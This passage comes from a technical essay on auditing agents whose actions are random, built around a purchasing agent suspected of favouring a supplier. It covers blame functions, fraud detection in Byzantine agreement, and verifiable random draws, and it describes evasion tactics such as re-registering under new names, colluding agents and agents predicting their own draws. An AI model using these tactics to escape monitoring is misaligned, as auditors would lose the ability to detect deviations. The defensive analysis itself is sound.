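A false discovery rate of 5 percent applies to the list as a whole, so an accused agent's operator can fairly object that it doesn't limit the chance that this particular agent was wrongly accused. Suppose that 90 more agents in the fleet, all from one operator, send nearly every order to C. A list of 100 names requires a ratio of only 2,000. An agent from a different operator could then be listed with that ratio, even though at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it would be only about 67 percent likely to deviate. The average rate of false accusations stays below 5 percent because the list includes the 90 obvious cases along with the doubtful ones. If all 9,999 other agents deviated blatantly, a ratio of 20 would be enough to accuse the one honest agent. Under Bonferroni's method, the ratio needed to accuse it would not depend on how the others behaved.

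Statisticians can reply with the local false discovery rate, which is the posterior probability that an agent with this much evidence against it is honest. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, keeping that probability below 5 percent requires a ratio of about 19,000, regardless of which other agents are on the list. This is close to the 20,000 that e-BH required for ten accusations, because ten accusations among 10,000 agents is also a rate of 1 in 1,000. The two thresholds differ when the list mixes different kinds of agents, as it does with the 90 from one operator.

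Calculating the local rate requires a base rate, which an auditor can estimate from a large fleet only after deciding which agents are comparable. Including the 90 blatant cases would make every other agent look guiltier. Excluding them makes sense if their operator has a private deal with C, but not if all the operators bought the same software. An error in the reference copy would distort the local rate as well. An auditor can still treat the e-BH list as grounds for suspicion and use it to decide which agents to investigate. Before publicly accusing one of them, the auditor should be able to defend the evidence against that agent without relying on the other agents listed.

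## Finding the deviator when several agents' random choices combine

An investigation can also start from a bad outcome that several agents produced together. Suppose the purchasing agent sends each order to supplier C with probability 0.01, and a second agent, which checks prices, claims to skip the check on a random 1 percent of orders. If both follow their policies, an order goes to C unchecked with probability 0.0001. The company places one very large order, which goes to C unchecked, and C overcharges. The company suspects that one of the agents deviated, but the log of that order looks the same whichever agent deviated.

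A longer log often helps, because an agent's overuse of C shows up in its own record. It helps less when agents react to each other. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby et al., 2022) describes two players who take turns moving a marker along a line, starting ten steps to the right of zero. Each player should toss a fair coin and move right on heads and left on tails. An honest walk eventually reaches zero with probability 1, so if the marker never does, somebody cheated. Counting each player's moves may not reveal who, because the cheat sees every earlier move and can go right when the marker nears zero and left when it is safely away, keeping the share of right moves close to half.

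### Blame functions

A blame function is a rule that names one player for every log in which the players miss a target. The target is the set of acceptable logs, such as those in which the marker reaches zero or the large order doesn't go to C unchecked. Alon and colleagues call a target δ-testable if some blame function satisfies the following condition for every player, however that player deviates while the others follow their policies:

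P(the players miss the target and the function blames someone else) ≤ δ

They prove that if honest players reach the target with probability above 1 − ε, the target is δ-testable with

δ = 2 × √((number of players − 1) × ε)

For two players and an ε of 0.0001, this gives a limit of 2 × √0.0001, or 0.02. With the same ε, the limit rises to 0.06 for ten players and to about 2 for 10,000, which is too high to restrict δ. To get δ down to 0.001 with two players, honest play would have to miss the target less than once in 4 million attempts. If honest players reach the target with probability 1, as in the random walk, δ can be zero.

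As with a false-accusation rate, a δ of 0.02 doesn't mean 98 percent of accusations are correct. Suppose the company always blames the purchasing agent when the large order goes to C unchecked. If the checking agent deviates by skipping every check, the bad outcome occurs with probability 0.01, when the honest purchasing agent happens to pick C. The company's rule stays within the limit of 0.02, but every accusation it produces in this case is false. Always blaming the checking agent instead would only expose that agent to the same error. Alon and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that the square root in the theorem can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

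The guarantee is more useful against a player who makes failure likely. If one player's deviation makes the group certain to miss the target, the function identifies that player with probability at least 0.98.

### The example of adjacent ones

Alon and colleagues can write down the blame function for one example. Players A and B take turns writing an endless sequence of zeros and ones, A in odd periods and B in even ones. In period n, the player whose turn it is should write a 1 with probability μ/n, where μ is small. The players miss the target if A ever writes a 1 and B writes a 1 in the next period. With μ at 0.012, honest players miss the target with probability just under 0.0001, so the theorem again gives a limit of 0.02.

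The blame function works as follows:

1. For every 1 that A writes, in period n, the observer adds μ/(n + 1) to a total. This is the chance that an honest B also writes a 1 in the next period.
2. If the total exceeds μ, the observer blames A. Otherwise, the observer blames B.

An honest A writes so few ones that the total averages less than μ². Since the total is nonnegative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds μ with probability less than μ, so the observer rarely blames an honest A, whatever B does. The observer blames an honest B only if the total is at most μ. The total is an upper limit on the chance that an honest B completes a pair, so the observer blames an honest B with probability at most μ. The error is therefore at most 0.012, somewhat better than the theorem's bound.

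The rule in effect gives A an allowance of 0.012. Writing a 1 on each of the first three turns uses 0.011 of it, and a fourth 1 would exceed it. If A stops after three 1s and B has honestly written a 1 after one of them, the observer blames B.

### Why a blame function exists

The rule for the random walk is more complicated. We first look for a player who tossed too many heads, and then for the player whose moves offset the other's effect on the marker's squared distance from zero. Honest moves raise that squared distance by an average of 1, wherever the marker is. From position 5, for example, an honest move leads to 4 or 6, whose squares average 26, one more than 25. A cheat who avoids zero without tossing noticeably too many heads has to keep the marker unusually close to zero, so the cheat's own moves must lower the squared distance.

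This identifies the cheat with certainty only after infinitely many moves. An honest walk from position 10 has about a 0.8 percent chance of not reaching zero within a million moves, and the theorem then gives a δ of about 0.18. Halving δ would take 16 times as many moves. Alon and colleagues note that, for walks of limited length, their explicit rule has a far weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

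For other targets, the theorem says only that a blame function exists. The proof begins by supposing that the observer knows how each player would deviate. The observer can then calculate a likelihood ratio for each player and blame the one with the highest. Let E be the set of logs for which this rule blames B. On all of them, B's ratio is at least as high as A's, and from this Alon and colleagues derive:

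P(E if only A deviates)² ≤ P(E if both deviate) × P(E if both are honest) ≤ ε

With two players, a deviating A therefore gets B blamed with probability at most √ε, or 0.01 in the example.

A real observer doesn't know the deviations, so the proof uses a game in which an adversary picks the deviator and the deviation, and the observer picks whom to blame. The observer has a good reply to every choice the adversary can make, including random ones. The minimax theorem then implies that a single rule works equally well against all of them, though it may sometimes choose at random whom to blame. The observer can remove this randomness by always blaming the player the rule is most likely to blame. Doing so at most doubles the error, which explains the 2 in the formula. The proof doesn't give an auditor a way to calculate the rule, and for a marker that moves on a two-dimensional grid, Alon and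 colleagues leave finding one as an open problem.

### The assumption of a single deviator

The theorem also assumes that at most one player deviates and all the others follow their claimed policies exactly. Alon and colleagues say that their proof fails when players deviate jointly, and they don't know whether a similar result holds in that case. If the purchasing agent and the checking agent run on the same language model, one faulty update could change both, and the blame function would still return only one.

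Game theorists want to name a deviator so that the other players can punish it. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, use a blame function to hold players to an agreement in an endless game. If the players miss the agreement's target, the function names one of them, and the others keep that player's payoff close to the lowest level they can enforce. A player can rarely get someone else blamed, so cheating gains it almost nothing. If the threat works and nobody cheats, the players miss the target only by chance, and anyone they punish is innocent. This happens too rarely to undermine the agreement.

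### Coordinated choices and rigged coins

Deviating agents can also work together. Suppose two purchasing agents at different companies each place one order a day. Both send 1 percent of their orders to C, as they claim, but always on the same days. Each log alone looks normal. If the agents chose independently, the probability that both would use C on a given day would be 0.0001. With this coordination, it is 0.01. Each shared day multiplies the evidence by 100, so two are enough to pass 1,000. But unless the logs record which agent chose first, the auditor can't tell whether one copied the other, or which one did.

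Computer scientists have built tests for such patterns into protocols for Byzantine agreement. In this problem, n computers, or nodes, must settle on one of two values by exchanging messages, although some are corrupt and may misbehave in any way. In the hardest version, an adversary controls the corrupt nodes, sees everything the honest ones do and can delay any message. No deterministic protocol can then guarantee agreement, even if only one node might crash. Protocols from the 1980s avoid this limit by having undecided nodes toss coins until enough of the tosses agree, but the expected time grows exponentially with n.

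A shared coin would be much faster. To make one, the nodes count each head as +1 and each tail as −1, add up all the tosses, and use the sign of the total. But the corrupt nodes can wait for the honest tosses and then choose their own to get the sign they want.

King and Saia (2018), in *Correction to "Byzantine Agreement in Expected Polynomial Time"*, summarise a remedy they had published two years earlier. Corrupt nodes can keep spoiling the coin only if their tosses offset the honest ones unusually often, and honest nodes can eventually detect this and ignore them. The correction was necessary because they had overlooked that the adversary can decide how many fair tosses take place in a round by delaying some of the honest nodes. Even fair coins may therefore produce totals with an unusual distribution.

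*Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience* (Huang, Pettie and Zhu, 2022) reports that correcting the protocol lowered the share of corrupt nodes it tolerates from about one in 2.4 million to about one in 870 million. Another version by King and Saia tolerates one in 400, but its computations take exponential time.

### Scores for single nodes and for pairs

Huang and colleagues raised the tolerated share to almost a quarter. In their protocol, every node tosses m coins per round, and the nodes record each other's totals. After many rounds, they calculate two kinds of score:

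- Deviation score of a node: the sum, over all rounds, of the square of its total.
- Correlation score of two nodes: the sum, over all rounds, of one node's total multiplied by the other's.

The square of an honest node's total averages at most m per round, and the product of two honest nodes' totals averages zero. A node gets a high deviation score if its individual rounds are too lopsided, even if its heads and tails balance in the long run. Two nodes get a high correlation score if they tend to lean the same way in the same rounds.

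An example with 100 nodes, 20 of them corrupt, shows why cheating must show up in one of these scores. The adversary can also hold up the messages of 20 honest nodes, which leaves 60 honest nodes. The square of their combined total averages 60m. In about half of all rounds, this total has the wrong sign for the adversary, and the corrupt nodes have to cancel it. The square of the corrupt nodes' combined total must therefore average about 30m, but with fair coins it would average only 20m. Since the square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus twice the product of each pair, the extra 10m has to raise some node's deviation score or some pair's correlation score. With 25 corrupt nodes, both figures are 25m, and the tests may find nothing.

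A very high deviation score is strong evidence against one node, but a very high correlation score between two nodes shows only that at least one of them is corrupt, because a corrupt node can copy an honest node's tosses.

### Gradual penalties

The nodes reduce suspects' influence rather than expelling them. Every node starts with a weight of 1, which multiplies its tosses in the shared total. After a long series of rounds, the nodes compare the scores with limits that honest nodes almost never exceed. A node whose deviation score is too high loses weight. If a pair's correlation score is too high, both nodes lose the same amount. The deductions depend on how far the scores exceed the limits, and they stop if a node's weight reaches zero.

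The penalties are gradual because delayed messages leave honest nodes with slightly different records. Under an all-or-nothing rule, two honest nodes whose records fell on opposite sides of a limit would expel different suspects and could then disagree about the shared coin. Huang and colleagues consider such disagreements one reason King and Saia's protocols tolerate so few corrupt nodes. They designed their own deductions so that small differences between records cause only small differences between weights.

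Honest nodes sometimes lose weight because a corrupt node has copied them. But every pair that exceeds the limit almost certainly contains a corrupt node, and the corrupt node loses at least as much weight as its partner. So the honest nodes as a group lose no more weight than the corrupt ones, apart from a small error due to the differing records. In the example, the 20 corrupt nodes have only 20 units of weight to lose, so the 80 honest ones keep about 60 or more. Once the corrupt nodes have no weight left, each round has a reasonable chance of producing a coin that the honest nodes agree on. If they are unlucky and still don't agree, they reset every weight to 1 and start again.

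### Almost a third

No protocol can solve this problem if a third or more of the nodes are corrupt. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection* (Huang, Pettie and Zhu, 2022) presents a protocol that tolerates any number below that limit, using a different test. It first describes how corrupt nodes could evade correlation scores. They cancel the honest total when it has the wrong sign for the adversary and copy it when it has the right sign. Their totals then look like those of honest nodes. Cancelling produces negative correlations with honest nodes and copying produces positive ones, so these offset each other over many rounds.

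The new protocol makes copying useless to the adversary. Before tossing, nodes that already know the majority value add it to the total many times. If enough nodes know the value, these additions determine the coin's outcome and everyone agrees. Otherwise, the adversary can prevent agreement only by keeping the total so close to zero that honest nodes disagree about its sign. To do this, the corrupt nodes must cancel the honest total whether it is positive or negative, which creates a negative correlation between honest and corrupt nodes that grows over time. The nodes therefore need to look only for pairs with strongly negative correlation scores.

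Each pair that exposes a corrupt node consists of that node and an honest one, and both lose the same amount of weight. With 100 nodes, 33 of them corrupt, the 67 honest nodes can lose about 33 units of weight in total. In the worst case, about half of the honest nodes end up with almost no influence. The protocol still works because, among the nodes taking part, honest nodes outnumber corrupt ones by at least 34 to 33, and the equal deductions preserve that majority.

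The table shows how the protocols compare. Running time here means the longest chain of message delays, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

| Protocol | Share of corrupt nodes tolerated | Running time with n nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bracha's protocol of 1984, without fraud detection | Under 1 in 3 | Exponential |
| King and Saia, with exponential computation | Under 1 in 400 | n^2.5 |
| King and Saia, with polynomial computation | Under 1 in 870 million | n^3 |
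| Huang and colleagues, deviation and positive correlation | Under 1 in 4 | n^4 to n^8 |
| Huang and colleagues, negative correlation only | Under 1 in 3 | n^4 to n^12 |

The higher powers apply when the share of corrupt nodes is close to the limit.

### Naming a culprit or limiting influence

A blame function protects each innocent player individually, because each has at most a δ chance of being blamed for someone else's deviation. But it assumes a single deviator, and there may be no known way to compute it. The agreement protocols can handle a large group of colluding nodes using simple sums, but they need many rounds and a claimed policy as simple as a fair coin. They also protect honest nodes only as a group, so a particular honest node can still lose all its weight.

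A weight of zero is therefore much weaker than an accusation. If a correlation test flags the two purchasing agents that use C on the same days, their companies can reasonably route fewer orders through both while they investigate. But if one agent copied the other, publicly accusing both would accuse an innocent one. To find out which agent copied, the companies need information beyond the correlation score, such as reliable timestamps or evidence that one agent could see the other's orders.

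## Completeness and accuracy as probabilistic guarantees

PeerReview is designed to have correct nodes expose every faulty node and never a correct one. When nodes sample their actions, an auditor can rule out false accusations completely only by letting most deviations go undetected. The auditor can instead allow each guarantee to fail with a small, stated probability.

### Accuracy without exceptions

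Suppose an auditor accuses the purchasing agent whenever it produces a particular log. If the claimed policy gives that log a positive probability, however small, an honest agent may produce it and be wrongly accused. A rule that never accuses an honest agent can therefore accuse only after logs that have zero probability under the claimed policy. Since a log's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each of these logs must contain at least one action that the policy gives zero probability.

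Under such a rule, the auditor can still catch an agent that pays a supplier outside its approved list, but can never accuse an agent that only changes how often it takes permitted actions, even if it sends every order to supplier C.

No finite log of permitted actions can prove a deviation, however long it is, because the claimed policy gives every such sequence a positive probability. In an infinite log, an honest agent's share of orders to C would settle at 1 percent with probability 1, so a share of 3 percent would prove a deviation.

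### The relaxed definitions

The following definitions are not established ones. They combine PeerReview's two requirements with the error rates of sequential tests:

- Accuracy: if an agent follows its claimed policy, the probability that the auditor ever accuses it is at most alpha.
- Completeness: if an agent's actual policy has a KL divergence of at least D from its claimed policy on every action, the auditor accuses it within n actions with probability at least 1 − beta.

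For the purchasing agent, the auditor could set alpha at 0.001, beta at 0.05 and D at 0.0132. This value of D is the divergence of an agent that uses C with probability 0.03. The running bet on 0.03 with a threshold of 1,000 then satisfies both definitions when n is 1,300 orders, or 13 weeks. It also detects agents that use C with a probability above 0.03, because additional orders to C only raise the ratio.

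Without D, the completeness guarantee would cover an agent that uses C with probability 0.010001, and no auditor could meet it. The guarantee would be almost worthless without n, because an auditor could satisfy it by taking 27 years to catch the agent that uses C with probability 0.011. Any test with the same alpha would need at least about 230,000 orders, or 44 years, to guarantee a 95 percent chance of catching that agent by a deadline.

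D measures how visible a deviation is, not how much harm it does. An agent that never uses C has a divergence of only about 0.010, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, even though C loses all its business. The words "on every action" also exclude an agent that starts deviating late. An auditor who wants to cover late starts can count n from the first deviating order, but must then split the initial bet among possible starting times and accept a larger n.

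PeerReview, by Haeberlen and colleagues, has a separate rule for suspicion that lets correct nodes suspect another correct node for a while, but not forever. An auditor of sampling agents can follow this rule by adding a lower boundary to the test that follows an alarm, and withdrawing the suspicion when the test reaches it. With Wald's lower boundary of about 0.05, an honest agent clears itself after an average of about 324 orders.

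### Lifetimes, identities and fleets

PeerReview's accuracy guarantee puts the risk of a false accusation at zero, whether a node is audited once or throughout its lifetime. A risk of 0.001 per audit adds up over years of weekly audits, so alpha has to limit the total risk over the agent's lifetime.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one agent. Haeberlen and colleagues require strong node identities, since an exposed node could otherwise return under another name. With statistical evidence, an agent benefits from a new name even before anyone accuses it, because the ratio restarts at 1. If an agent uses C with probability 0.03 and its operator re-registers it after every 100 orders, the auditor has only about a 1 percent chance of accusing it under each name. Attaching the running evidence to the operator and the claimed policy is safer than attaching it to a particular installation.

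To guarantee accuracy for a whole fleet, the auditor also needs one of the stricter procedures for multiple tests. Completeness is also harder to guarantee for a fleet than for a single agent. If ten agents deviate independently and the auditor has a 95 percent chance of catching each one within 1,300 orders, the chance of catching all ten by then is about 60 percent. To raise this to 95 percent, the auditor would have to reduce the miss rate for each agent to about 0.5 percent, which takes roughly 2,000 orders.

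### Several auditors

In PeerReview, adding witnesses can't lead to false accusations, because every witness needs proof before it exposes a node. When the evidence is statistical, each additional auditor may falsely accuse an honest agent. If each of k auditors does so with probability alpha, the probability that at least one does can be as high as k × alpha.

Suppose the purchasing agent puts a random three-digit code on each order. Ten auditors each write down a different code and accuse the agent if the next order carries it. Each auditor has a 0.001 chance of accusing an honest agent. Only one of them can match a given order, so the chance that any of them accuses an honest agent is exactly 0.01. With a thousand auditors covering every code, an accusation is certain. Auditors who write down the same code add no risk beyond that of a single auditor, because they all accuse the agent on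 the same order.

The auditors can avoid the problem by averaging their e-values and accusing only when the average reaches 1,000. In this example, an auditor who guesses the code turns $1 into $1,000 while the other nine lose everything, so the average is only $100. The expected average for an honest agent is at most $1 however closely the bets are related, just as when one auditor averages over several possible deviations. This requires every bet to be fair given what all the auditors have seen. That condition is broken if, for example, one auditor sees an order and tells another who hasn't bet on it yet.

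Averaging slows detection when only one auditor suspects the right deviation. If the other nine find no evidence, that auditor's ratio has to reach 10,000 instead of 1,000, which takes about 175 more orders for an agent that uses C with probability 0.03. Auditors who examine different orders can do better by agreeing beforehand to multiply their ratios. If one finds a ratio of 40 in March and another finds 30 in April, their combined ratio is 1,200. Multiplying ratios from the same orders would count the same evidence twice.

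The average also has to include the auditors who found nothing. If nine of them don't report their results, the tenth can present a ratio of 1,000 as if it came from the only audit.

### Where chance enters other guarantees

PeerReview also has a probabilistic version. To guarantee completeness, every node needs enough witnesses that they can't all be faulty. In a system of 10,000 nodes of which up to 10 percent are faulty, that means 1,000 witnesses per node. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, seven are enough if the operators accept a 0.001 chance that some node has only faulty witnesses. Nodes can also forward only a random sample of the signed hashes they receive, which creates a small risk of missing a particular fault. With both changes, the number of messages grows logarithmically with the number of nodes instead of quadratically.

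Chance enters here only through the auditing. A faulty node may be lucky enough to escape, but correct nodes are as safe as before.

Cryptographers have defined accountability more generally. *Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposes a definition for protocols that rely on partly trusted participants, and applies it to contract signing, voting and auctions. Under this definition, as *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) describes it, a judge examines a run of the protocol and gives a verdict that blames participants. The verdict should be fair and complete relative to a list of constraints for that protocol. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) defines a fair verdict as one that blames no honest party, so fairness corresponds to PeerReview's accuracy.

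Completeness is narrower than in PeerReview, because the judge has to blame someone only if the protocol fails to achieve a stated goal, such as a correct vote count. Like D, the list of constraints limits which deviations the system is guaranteed to catch, but it selects them by their consequences rather than their visibility.

*Ordinos* (Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues, 2019) describes an online voting system in which a server signs an acknowledgement for each ballot and later publishes the list of ballots. A voter whose ballot is missing can publish the acknowledgement as binding evidence against the server. Many voters never check the list, so the security analysis assumes that they check with a certain probability. If each voter independently checks with probability 0.1, a server that drops 10 ballots escapes notice about 35 percent of the time, and one that drops 50 escapes about 0.5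 percent of the time. As with the purchasing agent, larger deviations are easier to catch, but here the voters' random checks pose no risk to an honest server.

Sometimes the evidence does not show which party misbehaved. If a voter reports never receiving an acknowledgement, the server may have refused to send one, the voter's device may not have submitted the ballot, or the voter may be lying. Graf and colleagues allow verdicts such as "at least one of these three misbehaved" and treat them as a weaker level of accountability.

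Cryptographic guarantees are also probabilistic, because an attacker could guess a signing key and frame an honest party. Even PeerReview's "never" assumes that nobody can forge a signature. The probability of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try is about 1 in 3 × 10^38. In theory, statistical evidence can meet the same limit on false accusations. If the purchasing agent uses C with probability 0.03, the auditor could still catch it after an average of about 6,700 orders, or 15 months. But a small error in the auditor's copy of the claimed policy would invalidate this guarantee long before then.

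*Accountable Byzantine Consensus* (2023) uses "probabilistic" in a different sense, to describe protocols in which every correct process eventually decides with probability 1, but two correct processes must never decide differently. The probability applies to whether the processes ever decide, not to the risk of blaming a correct one.

The agreement protocols that detect fraud from coin tosses are closer to the purchasing agent's case, since the nodes judge each other's random choices. When the behaviour being judged is itself random, an honest agent will sometimes look guilty, even to a perfect auditor with a perfect log.

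### Evidence that others can check

Accusers have to convince people who don't trust them. In PeerReview, those people can check an accusation by replaying the log. When the evidence is statistical, they can check it by multiplying the likelihood ratios themselves, provided that the log, the claimed policy and the suspected deviation are all beyond dispute.

The log has to be complete as well as signed. In the log that led to an accusation under Wald's test, 16 orders went to C. An accuser who presented only those orders could claim a ratio of 3^16, or about 43 million. The hash chain would show that 509 other orders are missing, and including them lowers the ratio to 1,326. A PeerReview witness can start its replay from a recent snapshot, but a statistical check needs every order since the test began. Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping log entries for at least some months, but a small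 deviation may take years to detect. The auditor and the operator could both sign the running ratio before deleting old entries.

The operator has to publish and sign the claimed policy before the agent acts. Otherwise, the operator can answer an accusation by saying that the probability of action C was 0.03 all along. Other people also need to be able to calculate each action's probability from the published policy and the logged inputs, because a dishonest agent that logs its own probabilities could record 0.5 whenever it wanted to take action C.

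When the auditor publishes a hash of the suspected deviation before the test, the hashed document should also contain the starting point, the threshold and any rule for changing the bets. But a single hash doesn't reveal how many others the auditor has published. An auditor could publish a thousand hashes under different names, each for a different code on the next order, and open only the successful one. A public register that requires auditors to open every hash eventually could prevent this, because anyone could then see the 999 failures and include them in the average.

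Graf and colleagues distinguish judges by the information they use. A public judge uses only public information, so anyone can repeat the verdict. A local judge can also use one participant's private data, but that participant may lie. If a company does not want to publish the prices in its purchase records, it cannot use a public judge. It could use a third type, an external auditor who receives evidence from the participants in confidence, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditor instead of checking the log.

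Later orders can also weaken statistical evidence, whereas later good behaviour does not affect a proof in PeerReview. Suppose the agent reaches a ratio of 1,326 and then sends only 3 of the next 300 orders to C, as expected under its claimed policy. The ratio falls to about 84. The accusation still complies with the limit on false accusations, which covers every moment of the agent's lifetime, but someone who checks the whole log will find much weaker evidence than the accuser reported. The accuser should therefore state which log entry took the ratio past the threshold and publish the later figures too.

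### Making the random draws verifiable

Operators can avoid most of these statistical problems if they build the agent so that others can check each random draw. CSAR, the protocol that Backes and colleagues designed to do this without making future draws predictable, works as follows:

1. The agent chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. Anyone can cube a number modulo n, which means cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by n. Only the agent, which knows the primes, can reverse this by taking cube roots.
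2. The agent and its witnesses choose a starting value together. Each publishes a hash of a random number and then reveals the number, and they combine all the numbers. The result is random if at least one of them is honest.
3. For each draw, the agent takes the cube root of the previous value and logs the result. A hash of this new value serves as the random number.
4. The auditor cubes the new value, checks that this gives the previous one, and recalculates the hash.

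At regular intervals, the agent also hashes the value before taking the root, because the security proof requires this. During setup, it has to show that every number has exactly one cube root modulo n. If a number had several, the agent could choose the one that led to its preferred supplier.

Backes and colleagues set four requirements for the random numbers:

- The agent can compute only what it could also compute if the numbers were truly random.
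- The agent can prove that it derived each number correctly from the starting value.
- Someone who has seen all the earlier numbers and proofs still cannot predict an honest agent's next number.
- All this holds even if some participants are dishonest during setup, so no agent can influence its numbers by choosing the starting value.

Suppose the purchasing agent converts each random number into a fraction between 0 and 1 and uses C only if the fraction is below 0.01. Its choice is now a deterministic function of a number that the auditor can check, so replay works again. One order to C with a fraction of 0.6 proves that the agent deviated. The table compares the average waits for an agent that adds extra orders to C:

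| Actual probability of C | Orders until a statistical accusation | Orders until the first provable violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 167 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 525 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 1,770 | 100 |
| 0.011 | 141,000 | 1,000 |

Halving the deviation now doubles the wait for detection instead of roughly quadrupling it, and an honest agent risks false accusation only if someone breaks the cryptography.

The overhead is modest. Computing a cube root for every draw took 1,200 microseconds on Backes and colleagues' server, but the agent can compute the last value in a block of 100 first and obtain the others by cubing, which reduces the average to 19 microseconds. Checking a number took about 6 microseconds. They also tested CSAR on a web server that billed its clients by picking stored files at random, where it increased the size of the log by 0.3 percent and the data sent to auditors by 4.2 percent. These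 tests used a 1,024-bit n, which is too short by current standards, and a longer one makes each draw slower.

CSAR doesn't stop a dishonest agent from predicting its own draws. If the purchasing agent knows that its 37th order will go to C, it can save the company's largest order for that position, and every choice will pass the replay. A new joint coin toss for each draw would prevent this. It would require many more messages, but an agent that places 100 orders a week could probably handle them. Backes and colleagues also considered including incoming messages in the hash, so that the agent couldn't calculate its draws far ahead. They rejected this because two dishonest parties could choose their messages to influence the result. For example, C could keep rewording its quotes until the draw came out in its favour.

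Auditors also see the agent's internal state, including any confidential data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could avoid this, but Backes and colleagues judged them too computationally demanding for nearly all applications.

The claimed probabilities remain uncertain even when the draws are verifiable. For language models, *DiFR* reports that over 98 percent of tokens match exactly when the provider and the verifier share a sampling seed, but that numerical noise still makes a statistical threshold necessary. If the auditor's copy of the purchasing agent gives C a probability of 0.012 instead of 0.01, its choice will differ from an honest agent's whenever the random fraction falls between these values, which happens on about one order in 500. A single mismatch in that range doesn't prove a deviation, but an order to C with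 a fraction of 0.6 does, because no plausible numerical error could raise a probability of 0.01 above 0.6.

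## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

So far, the purchasing agent's auditor has used a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as the threshold for accusing the agent, with no particular reason for that number. One way to choose a threshold is to estimate how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose the log and the base rate together give a probability p that the agent deviates. If the company accuses the agent, the expected cost is 1 − p times the cost of a false accusation. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p times the cost of missing a deviating agent. Accusing the agent is cheaper when:

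p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a miss)

If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a miss, an accusation is justified only when p, the probability that the agent deviated, exceeds 99 percent, which is odds of 99 to 1. If one agent in 1,000 deviates, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio from the log must exceed 99 × 999, or about 99,000. An agent that uses supplier C with probability 0.03 reaches that ratio after about 870 orders on average. At this base rate, a threshold of 1,000 would make sense only if a false accusation and a miss were equally bad.

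### Blackstone's ratio and Kaplan's formula

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. According to *n Guilty Men*, Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred, and the American judge Benjamin Cardozo put it at five for executions. If we treat these numbers as cost ratios, the purchasing agent's accuser needs about 650 orders under Cardozo's ratio, 700 under Blackstone's and 875 under Franklin's.

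Blackstone's ratio is a poor target for how often each mistake happens. An auditor who has missed five deviating agents and falsely accused one honest agent could reach ten to one without protecting anyone, by deliberately letting five more deviating agents go.

In 1968, the legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory to trials. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, his rule is to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the cost rule in another form. When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the usual standard in American civil cases. Kaplan expected the threshold to vary with the crime and even with the defendant. By the same reasoning, an accusation that would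 bankrupt a small operator needs more evidence than one that would lose a large operator one customer.

Kaplan's rule requires people to agree on the harms, and *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* reports that legal scholars still disagree about them after more than half a century. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* argues that mathematical methods are much less useful in trials than their supporters claim and conflict with other important values. Disagreement about the harms is a less serious problem for a purchasing agent, because many of them are financial, the company and the operator can agree on a ratio in their contract, and doubling that ratio adds only about 53 orders to the wait.

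### The cost of waiting

The cost rule assumes that the auditor has to decide now, but an auditor can usually wait for more orders. Suppose a deviating agent costs the company $1 per order and would handle another 10,000 orders if not accused. A miss then costs $10,000, and a false accusation costs 99 times as much, or $990,000. When the ratio reaches 99,000, the agent still has a 1 percent chance of being honest, so accusing it has an expected cost of $9,900. If the agent deviates, another 175 orders will, on average, make the ratio ten times as high and cost the company only $175, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

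How long to wait depends on how much harm each order does. A deviating agent's log ratio rises by 1 about every 76 orders. Balancing the harm done in that time against the lower risk of a false accusation gives:

upper boundary ≈ honest agents per deviating agent × cost of a false accusation / harm done in 76 orders

In this example, the boundary is about 13 million, which a deviating agent reaches after about 1,240 orders. If the agent cost the company $10 per order and a false accusation still cost $990,000, the boundary would fall to 1.3 million, which a deviating agent would reach after 1,070 orders.

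The lower boundary of Wald's test also depends on the cost of waiting. An honest agent's log ratio falls by 1 about every 108 orders, and someone has to pay to check those orders. The auditor should clear the agent at a ratio of roughly 0.11 if each check costs one cent, and at roughly 0.22 if it costs two. Higher waiting costs therefore move both boundaries inwards. If waiting were free, the auditor could keep checking orders until almost no doubt remained.

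### Deterrence and the chilling of honest conduct

The cost rule treats the base rate as fixed, but the threshold can change how many people deviate. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that courts should take this into account. A lower threshold deters some harmful acts, but it also leads people to avoid harmless activities that might get them punished by mistake. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent and how much harm or benefit those acts would bring.

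For example, if favouring a supplier does little damage and a low threshold would drive many honest operators out of business, the company should require very strong evidence. If the damage is severe and few honest operators would leave, weaker evidence may be enough. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) gives the base rate no central role in such a rule, because the rule aims to influence future behaviour, not to find out whether the defendant is guilty.

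Kaplow also points out that requiring more evidence can increase the number of false findings. Suppose 3,000 honest operators offer purchasing agents when the false-accusation rate is 0.002, so about six of them are falsely accused. If the auditor halves the rate by requiring more evidence, and this encourages 7,000 more honest operators to enter the market, about ten are falsely accused, even though each operator's risk has halved.

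Kaplow thinks the best rule is closer to the cost rule when the decision is about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug. He compares such decisions to medical treatment, where a doctor weighs the probability of disease against the benefits and harms of treating it. Removing a purchasing agent to protect future orders is a decision of this kind. Kaplow's objection matters more when the agent's operator is fined, because the fine is meant to discourage other operators.

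Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reject his approach. They think courts should ask which side's story makes more sense, based on its coherence and how much of the evidence it covers. They also think this method already fits well with the laws that guide people's conduct. An honest operator could also object to being accused on weak evidence just to frighten others.

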